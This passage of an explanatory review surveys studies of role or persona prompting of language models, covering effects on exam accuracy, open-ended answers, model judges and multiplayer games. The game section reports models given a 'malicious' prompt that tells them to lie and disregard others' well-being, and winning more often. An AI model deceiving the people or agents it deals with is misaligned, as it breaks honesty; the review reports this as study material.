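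The researchers think role prompts help by making the model work step by step. The effect was largest on tasks where GPT-3.5 normally answered immediately, such as joining the last letters of several names. Accuracy on that task rose from 23.8% to 84.2% with a role, but only to 53.2% with the instruction "Let's think step by step". The instruction did better than the role on two similar tasks, tracking a coin through a series of flips (98.8% versus 89.4%) and tracking objects that people swap (73.5% versus 67.7%).

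This is the best early evidence that a role can change how a model works, because writing out the steps is a different method from answering at once. However, the benefit depended on a weakness that later training has largely removed. Reasoning models have learned to write out a long chain of working before they answer, even without a role.

### No dependable way to pick a role

The large study by Zheng and colleagues used questions from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions on subjects from law to physics. None of the 162 roles significantly improved accuracy over the bare question across four families of models. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. No role significantly changed the accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

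Matching the role to the subject helped very little. A role from the right field, such as a lawyer for a legal question, raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points compared with a role from another field, or about four more correct answers per 1,000 questions.

Picking the best role for each question after seeing the results would have raised accuracy substantially. That gain could reflect luck rather than expertise, because 162 attempts at a four-option question will often include a correct answer by chance. Zheng and colleagues therefore tried to predict the best role in advance. One program identified a question's subject with 78% accuracy and assigned the role that had done best in that subject on other questions. Another learned which roles tended to succeed on which questions. Most of these methods were only slightly better than choosing a role at random, and for Qwen they were worse.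 If a mathematician role reliably improved answers to mathematics questions, knowing the subject should have helped in choosing a role.

An average effect near zero can hide many changes to individual answers. *Persona is a Double-edged Sword* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2024) compared answers to the same questions with and without a role. On AQuA, the role changed 40 answers (15.75%) from wrong to right and 35 (13.78%) from right to wrong, though some answers would also change if the same prompt were run twice. On a coin-flip task, the role changed 4% of the answers from wrong to right and 18% from right to wrong.

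In one of their examples, a model answering a mathematics problem about civil engineering chose the role of civil engineer, which matched the problem's setting but not the skill it required, and got the mathematics wrong.

In Kim and colleagues' study, Llama 3 8B did worse with a role on seven of twelve tests. GPT-4 seemed to benefit much more. Its average on the six tests outside arithmetic rose from 61% to 77%, but about 12 of those 16 points came from the letter-joining task, where its accuracy rose from 19.8% to 92.8%.

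Kim and colleagues generated answers to each question with and without a role, then had a model choose the better one. This avoids having to predict when a role will help. GPT-4 averaged 93.2% on arithmetic with this method, compared with 92.3% with the role alone and 91.1% without it. The method took about four model calls per question on AQuA.

### Roles that imply less ability

Some roles had large effects on older models, in the wrong direction. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, gave four models 19 roles defined by race, gender, religion, disability or politics, and tested them on 24 sets of questions. GPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average as "a physically-disabled person" than as "an able-bodied person". As a religious person, it lost 69% of its accuracy on college chemistry. (Both figures are relative, so a fall from 60% to 40% would count as 33%.)

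When asked directly, GPT-3.5 answered that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability. But when it played a physically disabled person, 58% of its errors were refusals to answer, in which it gave the disability as the reason. The other errors were wrong answers with no obvious sign of a stereotype.

One of the three prompt wordings told the model that its responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which encourages worse performance if the model associates the role with low ability. But the role of "a human", with the same wordings, made no significant difference, so the drops seem to come from the instruction combined with a stereotype. GPT-4-Turbo's performance dropped significantly for 42% of the roles, compared with 80% for the main version of GPT-3.5.

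More recent models may hardly lower their performance even when the role calls for it. Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026), in *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, gave three small reasoning models 1,568 exam questions, from elementary school to A-level. The models answered in six roles, from a kindergartener to a university teacher. Their average scores across the roles were almost the same as their scores without one:

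| Model | No role | Average across six roles | Questions above the role's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.6% | 91.5% | 89.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 85.9% | 85.3% | 81.1% |

The models often sounded like their roles but still solved problems that a person in the role could not. When Sarapat and colleagues explicitly told the three models to reply "idk" to anything beyond the role's ability, two of them kept to the role's limits better. Accuracy on those questions fell to 37% for Gemma and 43% for Qwen, while OLMo still got 80% of them right.

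Oh and colleagues suggest that training on checkable answers weakens the influence of a role. The contrast with GPT-3.5 fits this suggestion but does not isolate the effect of training, because Gupta and colleagues used different models, roles and wordings.

### Three requirements for a useful role

By 2025 the results conflicted enough that Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, asked what a role ought to do. They reviewed 21 papers that used roles to improve performance and found that 15 had tested only OpenAI's models. Some had no baseline without a role. They then proposed three requirements, each with its own measure:

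Expert advantage = accuracy as an expert − accuracy with no role

Robustness = the lowest value of (accuracy with an irrelevant detail − accuracy with no role)

Fidelity = (pairs of roles in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

Expert advantage should not be negative, and robustness should be zero. Fidelity measures how closely a model's scores follow the expected ranking of roles, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for a complete reversal. Suppose more specialised experts should do better, and a model scores 60% as an expert in mathematics, 64% as an expert in abstract algebra and 62% as an expert in groups and rings. Two of the three pairs of roles are in the expected order and one is reversed, so fidelity is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

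The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks. A role with no effect on any task would score 100% on this measure. Clear improvements were less common. Llama 3.1 70B did best, improving on 37% of the tasks with experts in a moderately narrow field. With experts in very narrow fields, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of the tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

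The gains came mainly from experts chosen for the individual question. Another model generated a broad, focused or niche expert for each question, for example in mathematics, real analysis or the properties of the ceiling function (which rounds a number up). Across all models and tasks, the focused and niche experts raised accuracy significantly. Broad experts and fixed roles such as "an expert in math" did not raise it significantly.

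A niche role may help by giving the model information about the question rather than through role-play. Calling the model an expert in the properties of the ceiling function also reveals that the question needs that function. A fair comparison would include a prompt that says "This question involves the ceiling function" and assigns no role, but the study had no such condition. The deforestation expert in Xu and colleagues' prompt has the same problem.

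Adding an irrelevant detail, such as the name Gustavo or a favourite colour, significantly changed accuracy in 14% to 59% of the tasks, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues report drops of almost 30 percentage points. The robustness measure somewhat exaggerates the problem because it uses the worst result from twelve names or six colours, and the worst of several results will usually look harmful even if the details are harmless. But irrelevant details also significantly lowered accuracy in a regression estimating the typical effect of each kind of role. Because details unrelated to expertise can change accuracy, a change after adding an expert role is weak evidence that the model is drawing on expertise.

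Accuracy only loosely followed the expected rankings of roles. On average, one more step of specialisation raised accuracy by 0.8 points and one more step of education raised it by 0.7, while a closer match between role and subject raised it by 0.2. In most tasks, specialisation had no significant effect.

The researchers tried to fix these problems by telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes, or by having them answer without a role first and then revise the answer in the role. This made the two largest models, which have at least 70 billion parameters, less sensitive to irrelevant details and preserved the benefit of expert roles. Smaller models generally did worse.

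### An explanation based on training

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, offer an explanation for the mixed record, which is that the effect of an expert role depends on the task. On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with the shortest version of an expert role and 66.3% with the longest. But expert roles raised the scores a judge model gave for writing, role-play and extracting information from text.

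A model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, then learns about tone, format and when to refuse a request in instruction tuning. Hu and colleagues propose that a role strengthens the behaviour learned in instruction tuning but weakens recall. If so, a role should improve the style of an answer but make its facts less reliable, and a longer role should increase both effects.

Some of their results fit. The longest roles did the most damage on MMLU, while a long "safety monitor" role raised refusals on a set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%, twice the gain from a short one. The account also predicts larger effects in models with more training in following system prompts. Hu and colleagues rank Mistral lowest in this respect and Llama highest, and Llama did suffer the largest loss among the instruction-tuned models. MMLU accuracy for five models was as follows:

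| Model | No role | Average over 12 roles | Matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

With a matched expert role, Llama's accuracy on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that merely failed to recall the facts should still score about 25%, so the lower score suggests another problem, such as answers in a form that the scoring program did not recognise.

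The result for Qwen2.5-7B is also hard to reconcile with Zheng and colleagues' study, in which none of 162 roles had a significant effect on the same model's performance on questions from the same collection. Hu and colleagues used more elaborate expert descriptions, which may explain part of the difference, but even their shortest ones lowered accuracy.

The theory also does not clearly predict which tasks a role should harm. Hu and colleagues attribute a loss of 0.10 points in mathematics (on a ten-point scale) to poorer zero-shot reasoning, meaning reasoning without worked examples. They attribute a gain of 0.40 in the reasoning category to better formatting. Both changes are smaller than the uncertainty they report for most of these scores, which is often around half a point.

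In one of their examples, the method differed as well as the answer when the model was given a role. Mistral-7B was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a role, it counted only one of the 36 outcomes as less than 3 and correctly answered 35/36. In the role of a mathematics expert, it wrongly counted nine outcomes below 3. A single pair of answers cannot show that the role caused the mistake, but average accuracy leaves out this kind of evidence.

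The last two models in the table are reasoning-distilled, meaning they learned from worked solutions written by a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. For these models, roles of every kind tended to raise the judge's scores for reasoning, coding and science. An expert role matched to the question's field did no better than a role from another field. Hu and colleagues think any long, structured prompt can trigger the reasoning these models learned. Like the farmer role's success on algebra in 2023, these results don't show that expertise itself helps.

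These gains do not extend to correct answers in general. Both distilled models became less accurate on MMLU, and R1-Qwen lost 18 points with a matched expert. The judge's average score over all eight categories rose only for R1-Llama, from 6.51 to 6.73, and fell slightly for R1-Qwen.

The models in the study's main comparison have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also differ in their training data and methods, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of instruction tuning. A better test would measure the effect of the same roles on one model after each stage of its training. Until someone does this with larger models as well, the account is a plausible hypothesis about small ones.

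Hu and colleagues also built PRISM, a system that trains a model to imitate its own role-prompted answers and to use the learned behaviour selectively. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on MMLU's factual questions stayed at 71.7%, in effect because PRISM used the role behaviour for only about 6% of them.

### A hundred scientific professions

The effect of a detailed role was much smaller in a recent study with a stronger model. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash with profiles from a public library of 503 professions. A typical profile is about 2,500 words long and opens with a role, such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician". It then describes the profession's methods, tools, common mistakes and standards for finished work, so it combines a role with many explicit instructions.

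Kassis matched 100 of these profiles to questions from nine science tests and compared each with four alternatives. One was the baseline prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", which is itself a minimal role. The others were the profile's opening sentence, a general guide to scientific rigour and a profile of similar length from an unrelated field. Kassis kept the user's message the same and scored the answers using fixed rules.

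The comparison covers 4,488 questions. Kassis reports how the matched profile differed from each alternative, which implies the following differences from the baseline:

| System prompt | Difference in accuracy from the baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Opening sentence only | −0.1 |
| General guide to rigour | +0.3 |
| Full profile from an unrelated field | −0.3 |
| Full matched profile | −0.6 |

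The 95% interval for the matched profile runs from −1.5 to +0.2 points, so a large average gain on these tests is very unlikely and a small loss is possible. No single test showed a clear improvement. Accuracy on a set of chemistry questions was above 90% with every prompt, which left little room for improvement. But on a test of difficult graduate-level questions, where the baseline scored 71.4%, the matched profile added only 0.8 points, and the interval included zero.

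The full profiles also produced 1.5 to 2.3 times as much output, and each successful answer cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much. The single opening sentence barely raised the cost and did not improve accuracy.

Technical failures in the experiment could have been mistaken for a benefit of the role. On the graduate-level test, 27.9% of the baseline requests failed at first because of errors at the model's provider, compared with 1.2% of the requests with a matched profile. Counting the failures as wrong answers would have given the matched profile a lead of 17.6 points. The general guide and the unrelated profile would have done just as well under that scoring, so expertise did not explain the lead. Kassis repeated the failed requests before comparing accuracy, and the lead disappeared.

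Kassis also tested the bioinformatician profile on 60 problems in which the model had to analyse biological data with software tools. These problems are closer to professional work than an exam is, and the profile was written for this kind of work. Over three runs of each problem, the model solved 56.7% with the baseline and 46.7% with the profile. The 95% interval for this 10-point drop runs from 3.3 to 16.7 points.

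Much of this loss came from the limits on each attempt. The model had 35 minutes and 600,000 tokens, counting everything it read and wrote, and an attempt that ran out of either scored zero. The system resent the whole profile at every step, so a typical profile of about 4,800 tokens would use 144,000 tokens over 30 steps, almost a quarter of the allowance. With the profile, 88 of 180 attempts hit a limit, compared with 61 with the baseline.

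In the first run, the attempts that finished in time succeeded at almost the same rate with the profile (87.9%) as without it (87.8%). This gives no sign that the profile made the analysis itself better or worse, but it doesn't prove that the model reasoned equally well in both conditions, because the profile affected which attempts finished. The loss matters to anyone who pays for tokens or sets a deadline, though a larger allowance might reduce it.

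Kassis works for K-Dense, the company that made the profiles, and so had an apparent interest in a better result. The study's main limitation is that it used one model at a low reasoning effort setting.

### A reported gain of 44 points

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on seven sets of questions and report gains of up to 44 points from combining an expert role with a request to think step by step (*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*). If the results held up, they would overturn much of the evidence against expert roles.

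The largest gain was Gemma 3 12B's on AQuA, where accuracy rose from 23.2% with the step-by-step request alone to 67.3% with the role added. Guessing among AQuA's five options would give 20%. But the same model, with no role, solved about 85% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, so it is hard to believe that it was almost guessing at algebra.

A scoring problem is a more likely explanation. The scoring program looked for the first text that could be an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E, and a long explanation can contain such a letter by accident. Other results also suggest a scoring problem. Gemma 2 9B scored 3.9% on AQuA in the role of a poet, far below what guessing would achieve. GPT-4o mini scored 20% as a poet but 79.5% as a politician, slightly better than in its best expert role.

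The main comparison is also biased towards roles, because Khan and colleagues tried several combinations of role and position in the prompt and report only the best one for each model and test. The smaller models had six such combinations and two baselines. If all eight prompts were equally good, one of the six would come first about 75% of the time. In the study, the role beat both baselines in about two-thirds of the cases. The researchers did no significance tests and included no reasoning models.

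### Whether accuracy is the right measure

Defenders of role prompts argue that tests with one right answer are poorly suited to showing their benefits. In their view, a model doesn't need a persona to choose between four options, but the quality of a legal opinion or research plan depends on what the writer notices and prioritizes and how the parts fit together. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) argues similarly that accuracy alone cannot capture the effects of a role. Luz de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not cover open-ended work, as does Kassis.

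The defence is correct that these studies don't rule out other benefits. For example, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* that roles made answers seem more expert but less clear. But the defence doesn't support the promise in Anthropic's earlier guide that expert roles make models more accurate. People who cast a model as a mathematician before asking for a proof usually want the proof to be correct, so accuracy is the obvious measure for that purpose.

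The tests can detect large effects from prompts. Asking GPT-3.5 to think step by step more than doubled its accuracy at joining letters, and giving it demographic roles sharply reduced its scores on ordinary exam questions. The tests would also have detected an expert role that improved reasoning by a similar amount. Small benefits are harder to rule out, especially where models already score above 90%.

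Correctness also matters in work that has no single right answer. A market analysis, for example, can still contain wrong revenue figures. If a role makes the analysis more thorough but some of its facts less reliable, as Hu and colleagues' account implies, a reader may notice only the added thoroughness.

The defence is stronger when the question is about strategy. None of these studies sorted large numbers of correct solutions by approach, so an expert role could have changed how the models solved the problems without changing their scores. A teacher who wants a different explanation might value that change.

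## Expert roles in open-ended work

A clinical guideline or a business plan can be good in several ways, so a role has more room to change how a model does the work. Ji, Lee and colleagues test this most directly in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took real requests in which people had assigned a role and compared eight models' answers with and without the role. Most of the models gave more detailed and complete answers with the role, but all eight became much worse at obeying explicit constraints such as a word limit.

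### From real conversations to matched pairs

Ji and colleagues searched two public collections of chatbot conversations, ShareGPT90K and WildChat, for requests that gave the model a role and asked for substantive work. One request asked the model to write a guideline on acute heart failure as a cardiologist. The researchers wrote two versions of each request, identical except that one left out the role. For example, "approach this as a data scientist using a framework" became "approach this using a framework". They discarded requests that depended on the role or still hinted at it after it was removed.

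They then added the same one to three constraints to both versions, such as "respond in exactly 8 sentences", a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. A program checked the answers and passed only those that met every constraint.

Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, played the user and extended each conversation to up to five exchanges. This produced about 1,340 pairs of conversations for each model.

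A program cannot check whether an answer shows expertise, so the researchers used checklists. For each request and each quality, a model wrote three to seven yes/no questions based on the version without the role. Qwen3.5-397B then applied the same questions to both answers, and the share of questions passed set the score:

score = 1 + 4 × (questions passed / questions that apply)

Ji and colleagues report changes in points, calculated by dividing the change in score by 5 and multiplying by 100. This slightly understates the changes because the lowest possible score is 1. Qwen3.5-4B's expert depth score rose from 2.56 to 3.55, or 19.8 points, but the share of questions it passed rose from 39% to 64%.

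### Gains in depth and losses in obedience

Expert depth covers such things as setting priorities, weighing trade-offs and noticing edge cases. Procedural completeness means that a plan, table or piece of code has all its necessary parts. The table gives the change in points when the role is present, and negative numbers are always worse:

| Model | Expert depth | Procedural completeness | Domain correctness | Avoiding unsupported specifics | Meeting all constraints |
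|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.8 | +13.7 | +6.1 | −2.5 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.5 | +12.5 | +6.6 | −1.6 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +19.6 | +12.5 | +8.0 | +0.1 | −27.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | +9.1 | −0.7 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +4.5 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −4.6 | −1.0 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | +1.6 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
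| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −30.1 |

The gain in depth depends heavily on the model's developer. All four Qwen models gained between 18 and 20 points, regardless of size, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. Without a role, Claude had almost the same depth score (3.26) as the largest Qwen model (3.24), so it had about as much room to improve. With a role, Claude's answers also became less correct and less complete. An average over the eight models would hide these differences because half of the models are Qwen.

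The loss in instruction following is more consistent. Gemini 3 Flash met all its constraints in 89% of cases without a role and 60% with one. The losses were largest on constraints that affect the whole text, such as length limits and forbidden words, and smaller on those for titles and section labels. In one case, the user wanted a search pattern to find mentions of a 13th-month salary in German text, and the added constraint banned commas. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. When given the role of "analyst", it added an introduction and an explanation containing four commas.

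The size of the loss deserves some caution. The eight models' success rates ranged from 75% to 89% without a role and from 52% to 60% with one. It is odd that a model with 4 billion parameters and Gemini 3 Flash scored so similarly with a role. Something in the role versions of the prompts may have made certain constraints hard for any model to meet.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) independently supports the direction of the effect. The study gave seven models the roles of fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat. In most rounds of long conversations, the models followed precise instructions less accurately than they did without a role. This gap was smaller in larger models, whereas in the Qwen models tested by Ji and colleagues it widened slightly with size. Google Cloud describes the same problem, warning that Gemini 3 may ignore instructions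 in order to stay in a persona.

The evidence that roles increase invented detail is weaker than Ji and colleagues' abstract suggests. The abstract says that roles increase "unsupported real-world specificity", meaning statistics, citations and names that nothing in the conversation supports, but the changes in the table are small. They are not statistically significant for two of the Qwen models, and GPT-5.4 improved.

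The abstract's wording fits a second test better. For six of the models, the judge compared the two answers side by side, and on this quality it preferred the answer with the role in only 22% to 36% of comparisons. Scores without a role were already between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5, so the direct comparison may have picked up differences that the checklists missed, and may also have exaggerated trivial ones. Nobody checked the facts in either test, so an accurate statistic without a source counts as a failure.

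### How much of the gain is length

The role also made answers longer, and a longer answer has more chances to mention an edge case. Ji and colleagues examined this in the Qwen models, where length increased most. They looked at pairs in which the answer with the role was between 0.8 and 1.2 times as long as the other. They also fitted a regression of this form:

change in score = a + b × log(length with role / length without role)

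When the two answers are equally long, the logarithm is zero, so *a* is the estimated effect of the role at equal length. The results, on the original scale from 1 to 5, were as follows:

| Quality | All pairs | Pairs of similar length | Regression estimate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.97 | +0.46 | +0.36 |
| Procedural completeness | +0.69 | +0.23 | +0.21 |
| Avoiding unsupported specifics | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.01 |

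Ji and colleagues correctly conclude that the gains in depth and completeness "survive length control", but the gain in depth shrinks by more than half and the gain in completeness by at least two-thirds. The effect on unsupported specifics disappears, while the loss in instruction following barely changes.

Length is a mediator here rather than a confound, because the role improves answers partly by making them longer. Someone who adds a role therefore gets the whole gain. But the study has no condition with an instruction such as "Give a detailed answer", so it cannot show whether asking for detail would work as well.

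### Why later turns are harder to interpret

The first answers give the cleanest comparison because the two prompts differ only in the role. After that, the simulated user responds to what the model wrote. If an answer mentions drug doses, the next question may be about doses, while a vaguer answer may prompt a request for more detail. By the third exchange, the two models can have quite different tasks. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the later turns reflect where each conversation led, so they don't isolate the effect of the role.

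The simulated user also received the role in both conditions, so it could bring the role into a conversation that was supposed to lack one. This would probably make the role's effect look smaller. It could also affect the main results, because the judge scored individual responses throughout each conversation.

### Choosing a role for each question

In Ji and colleagues' study, the users had chosen the roles. Xiao and colleagues, in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, tested whether software could choose them. They wrote 1,140 questions for 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question under four conditions:

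- **No role:** a neutral system prompt.
- **General expert:** a short role such as "You are an expert economist".
- **Closest match:** software converted the question and the 38 role prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then used the nearest role prompt.
- **Shortlist:** the software found several close matches, and another model, Gemini Flash, picked one.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without knowing which prompt had produced them. These are four of the six, with the reported overall average:

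| Condition | Expert depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Closest match | 3.90 | 4.51 | 3.99 | 4.78 | 4.35 |
| Shortlist | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

The overall averages are nearly identical because the roles added depth and reduced clarity by similar amounts. Choosing from a shortlist worked slightly better than taking the closest match, but the trade-off remained.

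Some of the lost clarity may come from instructions in the prompts rather than from the roles. Xiao and colleagues designed their 38 role prompts to encourage professional terminology, which almost necessarily makes an answer harder to read. The short general role produced about two-thirds of the shortlist's gain in depth and about half its loss in clarity.

The effect of roles also depended on the kind of question. On questions asking for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain that gets worse on the stairs, the shortlist scored 4.40 and no role scored 4.38, which is practically a tie. On questions asking for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, the shortlist scored 4.32 and no role scored 4.44. Xiao and colleagues conclude that roles help most with advice, but in these figures the 0.02 gain on advice is much smaller than the 0.12 loss on explanations.

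### Whether model judges reward expert-sounding text

Both studies use a model to score expertise. If its scoring favours technical terms and a confident tone, a role could raise the score for depth without improving the answer's reasoning.

Language models acting as judges can favor wrong answers that sound expert. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model add invented citations and scholarly jargon to wrong answers, while the right answers stayed plain. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 79% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71% and Gemma 4 26B 51%, which is no better than chance. Warning the judges about this bias raised the figures to 91%, 83% and 75%, so they could evidently often tell which answer was right, but the scholarly presentation had swayed them.

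However, recent judges do not always favour impressive or lengthy text. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five models from 2026 and found that padding the better of two answers made all five less likely to choose it, by more than chance would explain. Adding an invented citation also tended to count against the better answer. A judge's bias can therefore raise or lower a role's score, depending on the judge and on what the role adds.

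Hiding the prompt from the judge doesn't help if the answer reveals the role, as the analyst's reply about German salaries did by beginning "As an analyst, I will provide…". In *The Silent Judge* (2025), swapping the labels "Expert" and "Unknown" between two answers shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18 percentage points.

Ji and colleagues checked their own judge by giving 200 pairs of answers from the largest Qwen model to three judges from other companies. The effects of the role on the scale from 1 to 5 were:

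| Judge | Expert depth | Procedural completeness | Domain correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B (original) | +0.35 | +0.49 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.37 | +0.63 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.28 | +0.60 | −0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | +0.52 | −0.15 |

Completeness is the best-supported gain, because all four judges rated answers as more complete with the role. Claude Opus 4.8's ratings showed almost no gain in depth. The judges disagreed on whether the role made the content more or less correct, so the changes in domain correctness, including Claude Sonnet 4.6's loss of 4.6 points, may depend on the choice of judge. The 200 pairs also seem atypical. Over the full set of the same model's answers, the original judge's ratings showed a gain in depth of +0.96, nearly three times the gain on the 200 pairs.

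Low agreement on correctness is common. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models judged individual qualities of answers. When two judges preferred different answers overall, they still agreed 92% of the time on which was more harmful, but only 64% on which was more factually accurate and 68% on which had the better strategy. Someone who assigns an expert role most wants to improve correctness and strategy.

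### What human grading would add

Three people graded 100 of Ji and colleagues' answer pairs without knowing which answers came from a role prompt. They agreed with the model judge about as well as they agreed with one another, but they used the same checklists as the judge, which a model had written. Their agreement with the judge therefore supports its reading of the checklists, but not the assumption that an expert would value the items on them.

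Experts in the field could test that assumption. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), a patent attorney and a model judge scored the same draft patents. Their scores agreed fairly well overall (a correlation of 0.72), but hardly at all on the strength of the claims, which define what a patent protects (0.10). Lay readers might not be a good substitute for experts. In one comparison in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred human writing over model writing 83% of the time, while lay readers did so 44% of the time.

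Even experts may struggle to judge the reasoning in an answer. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave medical models roles such as emergency physician, and three clinicians compared the answers without knowing the roles. When judging the safety of advice to patients, the clinicians preferred the answer from a medical role in 77.5% of the judgements they made with at least 50% confidence. When judging the reasoning behind decisions about how urgently a patient needed care, they made 96% of their judgements with little confidence.

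Those decisions did have reference answers. Emergency roles raised accuracy by about 20 points on emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 on routine ones. They also made the models choose "emergency" more often overall, so they changed the models' decisions and not just their explanations. That shift would raise accuracy on emergency cases and lower it on routine ones even without any improvement in medical reasoning.

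### One request in both conditions

An example from Ji and colleagues shows changes in both method and manner. A user asks for a framework, with Python code, to detect, predict and prevent sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. The answer must have exactly eight sentences. The two versions of the prompt are identical except that one includes the phrase "as a data scientist".

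Without the role, the model proposes training a random forest, a common prediction method that combines many decision trees, to forecast each patient's risk. It then proposes simulating measures such as giving antibiotics early. This standard plan would suit almost any group of hospital patients.

With the role, the model adds a step before training that generates artificial examples of septic patients to balance the data, since few patients develop sepsis. It also adds a tool that shows clinicians why the program flagged a patient. It then varies the treatment by injury. For brain injuries, it advises caution with fluids, which can worsen swelling, and suggests first considering drugs that raise blood pressure. For spinal cord injuries, it recommends large amounts of fluid.

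These are changes of method, because a program built from the second answer would process the data differently and recommend different treatments. The technical names and explanatory tone are changes of manner. The score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2, but this is only one pair of answers.

The new material also probably doesn't come from thinking like a data scientist. Although a data scientist would consider balancing the data, choosing between fluids and drugs is a medical decision. The advice on spinal injuries is also questionable. The model's justification is that neurogenic shock, a drop in blood pressure caused by nerve damage, often resembles sepsis. But that kind of shock comes largely from widened blood vessels, which fluid alone may not correct, so the resemblance is a reason to tell the two conditions apart before giving large amounts of fluid.

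## Assigned roles in games and other decisions

Games are the most direct test of whether a role changes strategy, because a program can record every choice and nobody has to judge whether an answer shows expertise or only sounds as if it does. Researchers have tried roles that vary widely in how explicitly they describe the behaviour wanted. "Do not value cooperation" almost tells a model which move to make, whereas "a car salesman in Lisbon" leaves the model to infer how such a person would play. If roles work mainly by naming the behaviour, less explicit descriptions should have smaller effects.

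### Prompts that name the conduct

*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) used the most explicit prompts. Three copies of a model played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or a related game, either chicken or the stag hunt. In chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. In the stag hunt, a player does best by cooperating if the other player cooperates too. In each round, the players exchanged short messages and then chose separately how to treat each opponent.

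All three players' prompts began "You are a competitive game player." The default prompt contained no other guidance on how to behave. The benevolent prompt added that the player also values cooperation, honesty and the well-being of others. The malicious prompt added "Do not value cooperation and do not value the well-being of others" and an instruction to lie if necessary.

In some of the games, the researchers repeated the system prompt at every turn. The players won these shares of those games:

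| Model | Default | Benevolent | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34% | 25% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 41% | 18% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6% | 12% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19% | 23% | 72% |

(The rows add up to more than 100% because players can tie.)

The malicious player won most often with every model. In all three games, a player who defects against a cooperator earns more than the cooperator, so the malicious player probably won by defecting often. But Chang and colleagues do not report how often each player cooperated, and a player can also win by making false promises. The benevolent player won less often than the default player with two of the models and slightly more often with the other two.

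Because all three players had the same role, these differences come from explicit instructions. The role alone did not ensure competitive play. In one sample game, a Qwen2.5 player with the default prompt opened by suggesting that everyone aim for mutual benefit, and all three cooperated in the first round.

Chang and colleagues mainly studied how the default player changed over a game, so they gave it the same yes/no questionnaire before and after. With Llama, the score for Machiavellianism rose by 36 percentage points after games against a benevolent and a malicious player. After games among three default players, it rose by only 6 points, which was not statistically significant. Repeating the system prompt at every turn made the rise larger (45 points). The researchers argue that repeating the prompt cannot restore the model's default friendly traits because the prompt omits them. Repeating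 "competitive" may also have simply strengthened the role. With gpt-oss-120b, the same score barely changed under these three conditions, but it rose by 11 points when the researchers repeated the prompt on about three-quarters of the turns, chosen at random. Changes in questionnaire answers may not match changes in play.

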